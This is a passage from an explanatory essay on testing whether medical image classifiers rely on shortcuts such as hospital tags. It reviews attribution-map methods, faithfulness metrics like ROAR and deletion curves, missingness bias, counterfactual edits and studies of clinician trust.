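1. Take the network under audit and train two others. One learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the classes, and the other learns to predict the attribute.
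2. Make attribution maps from all three networks for the same test images.
3. Divide each map into regions, rank the regions by average score, and take each region's median rank over all the images.
4. Calculate how closely the audited network's ranking agrees with the attribute network's, beyond what the balanced network's ranking explains.
5. Test whether the agreement could be due to chance, by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. Resample the images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.
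6. Calculate how much each region contributes to the agreement.

The fourth step uses a partial correlation. Suppose the engineer suspects that her network recognises the hospital, and divides each X-ray into four regions. Rank 1 is the most important:

| Region | Balanced network | Audited network | Hospital network | Audited, residual | Hospital, residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
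| Joint | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.88 |
| Upper bone | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Lower bone | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.12 |
| Corner with tag | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 1.08 |

A residual is the difference between a region's rank and the rank predicted by a straight-line fit to the balanced network's ranking. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two networks' residuals, which is 0.80 here. Each region's contribution to it is the product of the region's two residuals, rescaled. The corner with the tag contributes a lot because both networks rank it as more important than predicted. The lower bone contributes slightly more because both rank it as less important than predicted. A bright region on the final map may therefore be one that the audited network relies on less than predicted.

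Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on networks with strong shortcuts. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair. The audited network's training set contained 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who weren't blond, and only 50 people who broke this pattern. For the CheXpert chest X-rays, nearly all the women and almost none of the men had pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). For the ADNI brain scans, nearly all the scans of people with Alzheimer's disease came from men and nearly all the healthy ones from women.

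The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for the chest X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. When Achara and colleagues increased the share of training images that broke the pattern, up to 40 per cent, the correlation fell towards 0 for the X-rays and below 0 for the faces, so it tracked the strength of the shortcut. The networks' internal features were a poorer guide, because even in the balanced networks a simple classifier could predict the person's sex from them with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97. The contributing regions were in the lower part of the face for the faces and spread widely for the X-rays.

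Anyone with labels for the attribute can detect these shortcuts without OSCAR, by comparing the network's accuracy across groups. One audited X-ray network was right only 26 per cent of the time in its worst group, far worse than guessing. OSCAR adds an estimate of where the shortcut is.

To check the locations, Achara and colleagues weakened the network's internal signals from the shortcut regions and strengthened those from the task regions. In one of the face networks, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 21 to 75 per cent, while accuracy with shuffled versions of the map stayed at 21 per cent on average. This is good evidence that the map had found something the network used. For the X-rays, the same procedure raised the worst group's accuracy from 26 to 30 per cent in one network and slightly lowered it in another. The locations are therefore least certain for the diffuse shortcuts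 that make single maps so hard to read.

### When the comparison breaks down

The engineer can use OSCAR only if she already suspects an attribute, has labels for it, and can build a balanced training set. She couldn't build one if every arthritic knee came from one hospital and every healthy knee from another. Achara and colleagues had too few brain scans to balance sex and disease perfectly, and they stress that even the balanced network may use some shortcuts.

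Two networks can also use the same region for different reasons. Fluid around the lungs often collects near the bottom of the chest, where breast tissue casts a shadow. This region could rank highly both for a network that detects the fluid and for one that detects the patient's sex. The partial correlation corrects for this only if the balanced network also relies on the region. If it detects the fluid in some other way, the audited network could appear to use a shortcut when it does not.

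The chance test may also be too lenient. Most of the experiments used Grad-CAM, whose smooth, coarse maps give neighbouring regions similar ranks. Shuffling the regions destroys this smoothness, so chance agreement between two smooth maps can look more significant than it is.

OSCAR's single ranking for a whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that occurs in only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) combines OSCAR's comparison with SpRAy's grouping by calculating the contributions for each image and then clustering the images. In five datasets, this revealed several coexisting patterns with different error rates. An auditor could use these differences to decide which images to inspect first. This version still requires labels for the suspected attribute.

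### Does pooling provide evidence of reliance?

Pooling maps removes errors that vary from image to image, but not errors that all the maps share. Suppose the tag's score in each map is the sum of its real effect on the network, a boost of 0.5 from its sharp edges, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is independent, averaging 400 maps reduces its standard deviation to 0.05, but the boost stays at 0.5. If the tag had no real effect, the average would make a false alarm look very reliable.

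Comparing networks on the same images can remove the boost, if it is about equal in each network. This makes OSCAR and the zebra experiment more convincing than a cluster or an average from one network. But both still compare where the maps are bright, which doesn't establish how the prediction would change without the feature.

Pooled maps therefore give stronger grounds for suspicion than a single map does. They can point to a feature that nobody had thought of and to the images that contain it, as they did with the blue padding. If the engineer found a cluster of 40 maps all bright in one corner, she could remove the tag from those 40 X-rays and run the network again.

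## Does changing a highlighted feature change the prediction?

A bright patch over the hospital tag, whether in one map or forty, supports only a hypothesis that the network relies on the tag. If it does, changing the tag should change the arthritis score. The engineer can test this with an intervention, by editing only the tag and running the network again.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure by Yeh and colleagues, called infidelity, that treats the whole map as a hypothesis of this kind. Let φ be the map's scores, S the logit, and I the amount by which an edit lowers each pixel. Then

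infidelity = average over edits of (φ·I − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

The product φ·I is the drop in the logit that the map predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. Suppose the tag has 100 pixels, the map gives each pixel a score of 0.02, and the edit lowers each pixel's value by 1. The map predicts a drop of 2. If the logit falls by 0.5, the squared error is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25.

The result depends on the choice of edits. A plain gradient, by definition, predicts the effect of tiny edits well. But in a saturated network, it would predict no drop even if removing the whole tag caused a large one.

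### Deletion and insertion curves

Many tests change pixels in the order the map ranks them, rather than changing a named feature. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two such tests in *RISE*. The deletion test removes pixels in order from highest-scoring to lowest and records the probability of the class at each step. If the highest-scoring pixels are the ones that matter to the prediction, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

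Here are two deletion curves with invented numbers:

| Pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Map A does better, and nobody had to outline the correct region. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid such outlines because judging maps against them can penalise faithful ones.

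The tests still need a replacement for each deleted pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the inserted pixels form an oval on a plain background, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

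*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours the deletion test because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it. Sharply focused maps also tend to score better on deletion, and more spread-out maps on insertion, so the two tests can disagree about which attribution method is best.

Neither curve is a very direct way to answer the engineer's question. If the tag covers 1 per cent of the X-ray, only the first hundredth of the curve shows the effect of changing it, even when the map ranks the tag first. She would learn more by deleting the tag and nothing else.

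### A blank patch is also a change

If she paints the tag black and the arthritis score falls, the cause might be the missing tag or the new black rectangle. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much the replacement pixels can matter. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour, an ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen images like them.

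The distortion that blanks cause is called missingness bias. In medical images, it can push predictions towards "healthy". In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a network correctly classified as a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Masking skewed predictions the same way across many scans, even when the researchers avoided the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be. An arthritis network with this bias would give a lower score after the engineer blacked out the tag, whether or not it relied on the tag.

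Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after random masking. If p is a class's share of predictions before and q its share after, the bias is

Σ q · ln(q / p)

For example, if a network classifies half of the unmasked scans as tumours but only 10 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. Part of that shift may be legitimate, because hiding a tumour should make a "healthy" prediction more likely.

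Their correction, MCal, leaves the network as it is and applies a linear function to its logits:

R(z) = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the clean one. On medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the network or changing its architecture. It also improved the rankings from SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many masked copies of an image. I would trust it less for a single tag, because the correction removes the average effect of random patches, and a black rectangle in one corner may have a different effect.

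A vision transformer divides an image into patches, so researchers can remove a patch by leaving it out of the network's calculations instead of painting over it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends such networks for this reason. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which is based on breast scans, few researchers in medical imaging remove patches this way yet. Their results can therefore depend on the patch size, the fill, and whether they track the predicted class or the true one.

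### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of unfamiliar images with remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They make an attribution map for every training and test image, replace the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels the map ranks highest with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A better map should make accuracy fall further.

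One test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, removing useless features quickly lowered accuracy, which made the wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until informative features were removed.

On three large photo datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of the pixels and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad also did worse than random. Two closely related methods, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares each noisy gradient before averaging, did far better.

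This result is weaker evidence against the common methods than it seems, because the accuracy is measured on new networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network too. That doesn't hold when a shortcut and a real signal are both available. Suppose the tag alone allows 80 per cent accuracy and the joint alone allows 90, and the original network uses only the tag because it is easier to learn. A faithful map highlights the tag, and a new network trained without the tag learns the joint and gets 90 per cent. An unfaithful map highlights the joint, and a new network trained without the joint gets 80 per cent. ROAR ranks the unfaithful map higher because it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used.

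*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels give a retrained network an additional cue. If only images of arthritic knees have a tag, grey rectangles in place of the tags identify arthritis just as well.

The shape of the deleted area affects accuracy after retraining, even when its position is random. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from bird photographs without using a network to choose them. Retrained accuracy was 71 per cent when they deleted scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they deleted one solid rectangle. When they deleted 90 per cent of the pixels, the figures were 62 and 5 per cent. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered deletions leave most of the picture recoverable.

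Blurring alone can therefore improve a map's ROAR score, even though the blur filter has no access to the network and so can't add information about it. When Song and colleagues blurred maps with a Gaussian filter, retrained accuracy fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. This may partly explain the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

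### Testing the tests against a known answer

Researchers have begun to test the many metrics used to score maps. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the networks were about 99 per cent accurate, so their predictions had to depend on the shapes. The researchers made maps with ten methods on four networks, then checked which metrics gave better scores to the maps that matched the shapes.

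Average Drop, a common metric, did worst. It keeps only the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much the class probability falls. A map that highlights everything keeps the whole image, so it gets a perfect score. A map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two also scored well.

ROAD did much better. It blends removed pixels into their surroundings and compares the effects of removing the least and most important pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues' own metric, ARCC, did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on a set of artificial birds. ARCC combines ROAD with a check on whether the map stays similar when it is used to mask the image, and with a penalty for highlighting too much. That penalty suits small shapes but would lower the score of a faithful map of a network that relies on a blurred background, so ARCC's lead may not carry over to diffuse artifacts. ROAD also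 has a weakness, since Song and colleagues found that Gaussian blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the correct answer by intervention. They use computer-generated birds whose parts they can remove cleanly, and include birds with missing parts in the training data so that such images are familiar to the network. The importance of a wing is then

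g = f(bird) − f(bird without the wing)

On black-and-white silhouettes, plain gradients scored 0.500 and Integrated Gradients 0.510 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, while LIME scored 0.932. On a measure of overlap with the correct scores, however, both gradient methods scored slightly higher than LIME, though none of the three did well. On a table with three features, plain gradients scored 0.980 out of 1 for overlap. But the intervention there lowered a feature by only a hundredth of its range, and the effect of such a small change is close to what a gradient measures by definition. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well gradients would do if someone removed a whole tag.

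*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting several metrics and where they disagree, because the method ranked highest on one metric is often ranked lowest on another. These metrics all rate a method over many images and features, but a hospital with one suspect feature can test that feature instead.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the entire region of anatomy that a doctor would examine. They used 93,203 chest X-rays and five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion. They trained networks on whole images, on images with the lungs hidden, and on images with only the lungs visible. Because a lung-shaped hole still reveals the shape of the lungs, they repeated the masking with rectangular boxes.

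Networks trained and tested with the box around the lungs masked out still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every condition. For effusion, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.93 under every kind of masking. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray projection scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. So the rest of the image contains a lot of information about the diagnosis. Like ROAR, though, this experiment shows what a new network can learn, not what an already trained network uses.

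The results from the networks trained on whole images are better evidence of reliance, because Sourget and colleagues tested these networks on masked images without retraining them. For all five conditions, the networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, they performed near or below chance for some conditions.

Missingness bias could explain part of that gap. The networks' internal features for images without lungs had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with those for whole images, compared with 0.76 for images of lungs alone. The lung-only images may therefore have been less like the images the networks were trained on. The good performance without lungs is harder to explain by missingness bias, since unfamiliar images would normally make a network perform worse.

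Real signs of disease can remain visible when only the lungs are hidden. The heart still shows, and some of the fluid of an effusion, which lies around the lungs, may fall outside the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found the condition in only 2 of the 35 cases where one was present, and one of those 2 was an enlarged heart. This is one reader and a small sample, but it suggests that the networks mostly used something a doctor would not.

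The experiment doesn't identify what that was. SHAP maps highlighted pacemakers in some X-rays of enlarged hearts, which is easy to understand. In other X-rays, they highlighted places near the edge of the image, and the researchers saw no reason for this.

### The right region and the wrong feature

Sourget and colleagues ran the same experiment on 1,345 photographs of the retina, with networks that detect glaucoma. Doctors examine the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and compare its size with that of the cup, a hollow inside it. Each network here was trained and tested on the same kind of image:

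| Visible part | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the box | 0.44 |

These results look reassuring. The networks' predictions depended on the disc and were close to chance without it. SHAP also highlighted the disc, along with the edges of the photograph.

But a network that looks at the disc could be using its overall size, which isn't by itself a sign of glaucoma. To test this, Sourget and colleagues used the network trained on discs alone and slightly enlarged the visible area in the photographs of one class only. When they did this to the glaucoma photographs, the AUROC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried and stayed there, which means the network separated the classes perfectly by a size difference the researchers had added.

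This shows that the network responds strongly to the size of the visible area. It is less clear how much of its original 0.78 came from disc size, because the enlargement also exposed a ring of tissue that the network hadn't seen in training. A more specific test would change the size of the cup while keeping the disc the same, then do the reverse. Neither a map nor a mask can separate the effects of cup size and disc size, because the cup and disc overlap.

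### Editing the image instead of blanking it

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image with one feature changed. The simplest way to make one is to copy pixels from another image, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped laterality markers. Inpainting removes a feature and fills the gap with plausible background. A generative model can redraw the image as it might have looked with a different projection or without the disease.

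Such edits can expose a shortcut that test accuracy does not reveal. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), the researchers trained networks on data in which effusion was correlated with a particular X-ray view. Flipping the view in each image revealed that the networks relied on it, with a change rate of 0.593 under the strongest bias. Adding view-flipped images to the training data lowered the rate to 0.115. If the same generator made the edits for both training and testing, part of that improvement may come only from the network adapting to the generator's style.

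The main risk is that an edit changes more than the engineer intended. If a generator learned from X-rays in which tags often appear with arthritis, it might also widen the joint slightly when she asks it to remove the tag. The wider joint would lower the arthritis score, and she would wrongly attribute the drop to the tag's removal. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that generative methods explain one black box with another, which makes it hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's effects. Their method instead builds the edited image from evidence extracted from the classifier, without a generator. Its edits changed predictions while staying closer to the original images than those of the generative methods they compared it with.

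Other researchers restrict the edit to part of the image. Sourget and colleagues describe RadEdit, in which a user marks the area to change and the area to preserve. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) also limits where the image can change. The engineer can check any editor by subtracting the original X-ray from the edited one and looking for differences outside the tag. She can also have the generator redraw the X-ray without requesting a change. If the arthritis score still changes, the editor itself contributes to the effect she measures when she edits the tag.

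Some datasets already contain images with and without the suspect cue, so they can be compared without editing. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sorted the images in each ImageNet class by how strongly they contained such a cue, such as water in pictures of otters. They then compared accuracy on the images where the cue was strongest and weakest. All 89 networks they tested did worse overall on images without the usual cues. Real images avoid editing errors but differ in other ways too. An otter on land may also have a different pose, and knee X-rays with and without a tag may come from different scanners. Only an edit to the same X-ray holds the scanner fixed.

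### Comparing the tag with a random patch

Like DeGrave and colleagues, the engineer needs random patches as a control. Suppose she takes eight X-rays of different patients, none with a tag. She pastes the tag into its usual corner and records how much the predicted probability of arthritis rises. She then goes back to each original, pastes in a patch of equal size from another tag-free X-ray at a random position, and records the rise again. All the numbers here are invented:

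| X-ray | Rise with tag | Rise with random patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Without the control, she would have reported an effect of 0.24, a third of which any patch would have caused. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.106, so a 95 per cent interval for their average is

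0.16 ± 2.36 × 0.106 / √8 = 0.16 ± 0.09

or 0.07 to 0.25. The factor 2.36 comes from the t distribution for eight observations. The interval assumes that the patients are a random sample of those she cares about and that the differences are roughly normally distributed. With 200 patients and the same average and spread, it would narrow to about 0.145 to 0.175.

The interval excludes 0, so the tag raises this network's arthritis score by more than a random patch does. But other white lettering might have the same effect, which she could test by pasting in meaningless letters of the same size and brightness. An average of 0.16 could change many diagnoses or none, so she should also count how many patients cross the threshold for a diagnosis, much as the spurious score counts changed classes.

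Removing the tag from tagged X-rays can give a different answer from adding it to untagged ones. A network might predict arthritis whenever an X-ray shows either a tag or a narrowed joint. Removing the tag from an X-ray with a narrowed joint wouldn't change that network's prediction, because the joint is enough, but adding a tag to a healthy patient's X-ray would. An engineer who only removed tags from X-rays of arthritic knees would wrongly conclude that tags don't affect the network's predictions.

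Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend repeated runs on altered inputs in view of their theorem. For a feature that she can edit cleanly, I think these runs should settle whether the network relies on it. But the result applies only to the network she tested, that version of the tag, and patients like those in her sample. If the company retrains the network, she has to repeat the test. An effect near 0 at one hospital doesn't rule out a large one at another, where the bones may look different or the tag may be bigger.

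The result also doesn't show whether the feature is an artifact, which is a medical question. And the test covers only the feature she chose to edit. A network that ignores the tag could still recognise the specialist hospital by its scanner's noise, and pasting in a tag would not reveal that.

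## Does a map that looks right to a clinician show that the network is sound?

The engineer needs edited X-rays and the ability to rerun the network to test whether a tag changes the arthritis score. A doctor can check a saliency map in seconds without either. Harvard Catalyst, a clinical research centre at Harvard University, says that practices that use AI to help read chest X-rays already use these maps for quality assurance. A radiologist will probably feel reassured if the bright patch on the map covers the diseased part of the image.

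The reassurance a clinician takes from a plausible map depends on the claims that maps tend to highlight diseased areas and that clinicians who see maps make better decisions, including noticing when the network is wrong. The first claim could be true without the second, and neither would show what a particular network relies on.

### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Localization benchmarks test the first claim by comparing maps with regions that experts have outlined. A common score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the outlined region and the bright part of the map, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the bright part of the map covers those and 200 others, the IoU is 100/300, or 0.33. The hit rate, a more lenient score, is the share of images in which the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline.

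Arun and colleagues, who found that retrained chest X-ray networks gave dissimilar maps, also ran an early benchmark of this kind. None of the eight methods they tested located pneumonia or collapsed lungs as well as a network trained to locate them.

The study that Harvard Catalyst summarises compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, with radiologists on chest X-rays showing ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently outlined the same images to provide a benchmark for agreement between experts. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its IoU was on average 24 per cent lower than that of the three radiologists, and its hit rate was 29 per cent lower. The gap in IoU was widest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent, and the maps generally did worse on small or irregular findings. Grad-CAM had a higher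 IoU than the three radiologists on two findings.

The results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, show how hard these scores are to interpret. The networks detected the devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on the device in only about 36 per cent of the images. The networks may have used the devices, with Grad-CAM's cells too coarse to trace a thin tube, or they may have partly used other signs that a patient was very ill. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether poor localization comes from the network or the attribution method.

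Three-dimensional scans seem harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had made them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. This is one reader's judgement of one network, in a paper that proposes a rival method, but 0 out of 150 is hard to interpret favourably.

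### Why overlap can't settle reliance

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't tell the engineer whether her network relies on the hospital tag. There are four cases to consider:

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map that follows anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses the joint | Joint is bright | Joint is bright |
| Network uses the tag | Tag is bright | Joint is bright |

The joint is bright in three of the four maps. The more often the method produces a bright joint for a faulty network, the less a bright joint should reassure the clinician.

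Suppose a clinician starts out 80 per cent confident that the network is sound, or odds of 4 to 1. If the method highlights the joint for 90 per cent of sound networks and 10 per cent of faulty ones, a highlighted joint multiplies the odds by 9, to 36 to 1, and her confidence should rise to 97 per cent. If the method instead highlights the joint for 75 per cent of faulty networks, the odds rise only to 4.8 to 1, and her confidence to 83 per cent. These percentages are invented. A localization benchmark can at best estimate the rate for sound networks, because it doesn't include networks known to rely on an artifact. The rate for faulty networks has to come from experiments with planted artifacts.

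A faithful map that highlights the right region can also mislead, as it could have with the glaucoma networks that responded to the size of the visible disc. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that diagnoses melanoma from the lower left part of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the network used it, even if a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark lies in the same area. Chanda and colleagues call the uncertainty about which feature the network used the interpretability gap. They warn that people fill it through confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what they already believe.

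### Bright patches on wrong answers

In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) checked whether the maps look strange when a network gets a diagnosis wrong, as a reviewer might hope. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks, using VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays in which several radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding.

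Even when the networks were right, at most about 15 per cent of a network's attribution fell inside the boxes. When a network named the wrong finding on an X-ray, its map still highlighted real abnormalities more than chance would predict, by a pooled difference of 9.8 per cent. A reviewer could therefore see diseased tissue highlighted even though the network's diagnosis was wrong.

The maps may have been faithful in these cases. A network could respond to a real shadow in the lung but mislabel it, and a map of that response should highlight the shadow. The reviewer would be wrong to treat a correct location as a sign of a correct diagnosis.

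A map can also highlight the relevant region when the network misses the finding. Zain and colleagues call these misses attentive. They made up 51.4 per cent of the misses in one of the three networks, including all of its missed cases of enlarged heart. Zain and colleagues therefore advise against treating overlap as evidence of a correct diagnosis when a hospital is deciding whether to adopt a network.

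The audit also included the weight randomization test. After randomization, the maps from one network, a DenseNet, still had a correlation of 0.512 with the originals, which the researchers counted as a marginal failure. The correlations for the other two networks were 0.263 and −0.164. The audit is limited by its use of a single dataset with coarse boxes and by a selection rule that left out three important findings, including collapsed lung.

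### Heatmaps that follow the average patient

Disease tends to occur in typical places, so a map can overlap with it without following the individual image. Suppose fluid collects at the lower right of the chest in 70 of 100 patients and at the lower left in the other 30. A fixed template that always highlights the lower right will be correct for 70 patients, even though it ignores their images. A network whose maps are correct for 70 per cent of patients may be doing no better. Only the 30 patients with fluid at the lower left can distinguish its maps from the template, because the template is wrong for all of them.

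Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad made a comparison of this kind in an audit accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. They examined four vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. A Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), describes the heatmaps as attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input when it combines information from them. Attention maps are not gradient attributions, so the results don't transfer directly to Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients.

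On typical cases, the heatmaps located disease no better than templates based on average anatomy. On unusual cases, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma followed the individual image, but there was no sign that the two LLaVA models did. An ordinary benchmark would have hidden this difference because most of its cases are typical.

MAIRA-2 had the highest overlap score in the audit, but The New Indian Express reports that the two radiologists who took part preferred MedGemma's maps. The researchers suggest that a broader patch may be more useful to a doctor, who also examines the tissue around a lesion. That preference is reasonable for a reading aid, but it is a poor test of the model because a broad patch is compatible with more explanations of what the model used.

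The researchers also found that localization got worse when they removed diagnostic information. They suspect the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the bright region could result from the diagnosis rather than show the evidence for it.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested that possibility more directly by covering parts of chest X-rays and checking whether the answers of medical vision-language models changed. No method put more than 22 per cent of its heatmap inside the radiologists' outlines, and the overlap with the true region was never greater than the overlap with shifted or random regions. LLaVA-RAD's heatmaps did correlate with the effect of covering each region, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so there was almost no effect to explain. Two ordinary classifiers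 trained on chest X-rays passed the same tests, so the failure does not extend to every heatmap in radiology.

A correct answer and a map that highlights the lesion don't show that the lesion led to the answer, because a model can answer correctly without the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only version of MedGemma was right on 83.8 per cent of 80 questions about chest X-rays, while one of the human readers was right on 81.3 per cent. The answers were unevenly distributed, so always giving the most common one would have scored about 76 per cent, and the model's lead over that strategy was not statistically significant.

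*Cross-modal triage network* (2026) evaluates a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. An expert graded 116 of the system's attention heatmaps and found 54.3 per cent acceptable. Another 26.7 per cent missed the disease altogether, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other hardware. In a separate check of 100 cases, agreement between the system's severity ratings and a radiologist's was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two results are compatible because locating disease and judging its severity are different tasks. But a hospital that approved the system because most of its maps looked right would know very little about whether its severity ratings were accurate.

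### Trust follows agreement with the map

The second claim is about the people who look at the maps. For *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rainey, Bond and colleagues recruited 12 British radiographers qualified to write diagnoses. Each read 18 examinations of arms, hands or shoulders. For each one, they saw the X-rays, then a Grad-CAM map, then the network's classification of normal or abnormal.

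The system's verdict matched the radiographers' consensus on 26 of the 30 examinations in the study, but for abnormal examinations, the participants disagreed with its maps 45.8 per cent of the time. Their trust in the system correlated more strongly with agreement with the map (about 0.5 to 0.6, depending on the measure) than with agreement with the verdict (about 0.3 to 0.4). They almost never said they would change their own diagnosis.

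With only 12 participants, the exact correlations are uncertain. If the pattern holds more generally, it is useful only when the maps are faithful, because an unfaithful map that highlights the joint would raise trust in a network that relies on the hospital tag.

Other studies mostly find that explanations increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies, which covered both images and tables of patient data. Trust rose in five, didn't change significantly in three, and rose or fell depending on the explanation in two. A larger review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), found that trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly.

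Not all of these explanations were attribution maps. Chanda and colleagues found that dermatologists trusted a melanoma system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its predictions. To build the system, 14 dermatologists first annotated 3,611 images of skin lesions with the features they saw, according to the study's 2023 preprint. The system learned to detect those features and diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two. The 116 clinicians in the study saw the names of the detected features and outlines of where they were.

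That design narrows the interpretability gap because the diagnosis follows by rule from the named features. But the part of the system that reports an irregular pigment pattern could still be responding to something else in the outlined area.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a follow-up that tracked clinicians' eye movements, found a benefit beyond trust. In the part of the study that used eye-tracking equipment, clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 84.0 per cent with the system's predictions alone and 86.3 per cent when they also saw explanations. This is encouraging for explanations in a dermatologist's vocabulary, but it is not evidence about gradient maps.

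### Better diagnoses, but not because of the map

Ud Din and colleagues also counted 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, usually their diagnostic accuracy, and classified the result as positive in 23. These results are weaker evidence for explanations than they seem because of what the clinicians' performance was compared with.

One of their positive examples is a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans under three conditions:

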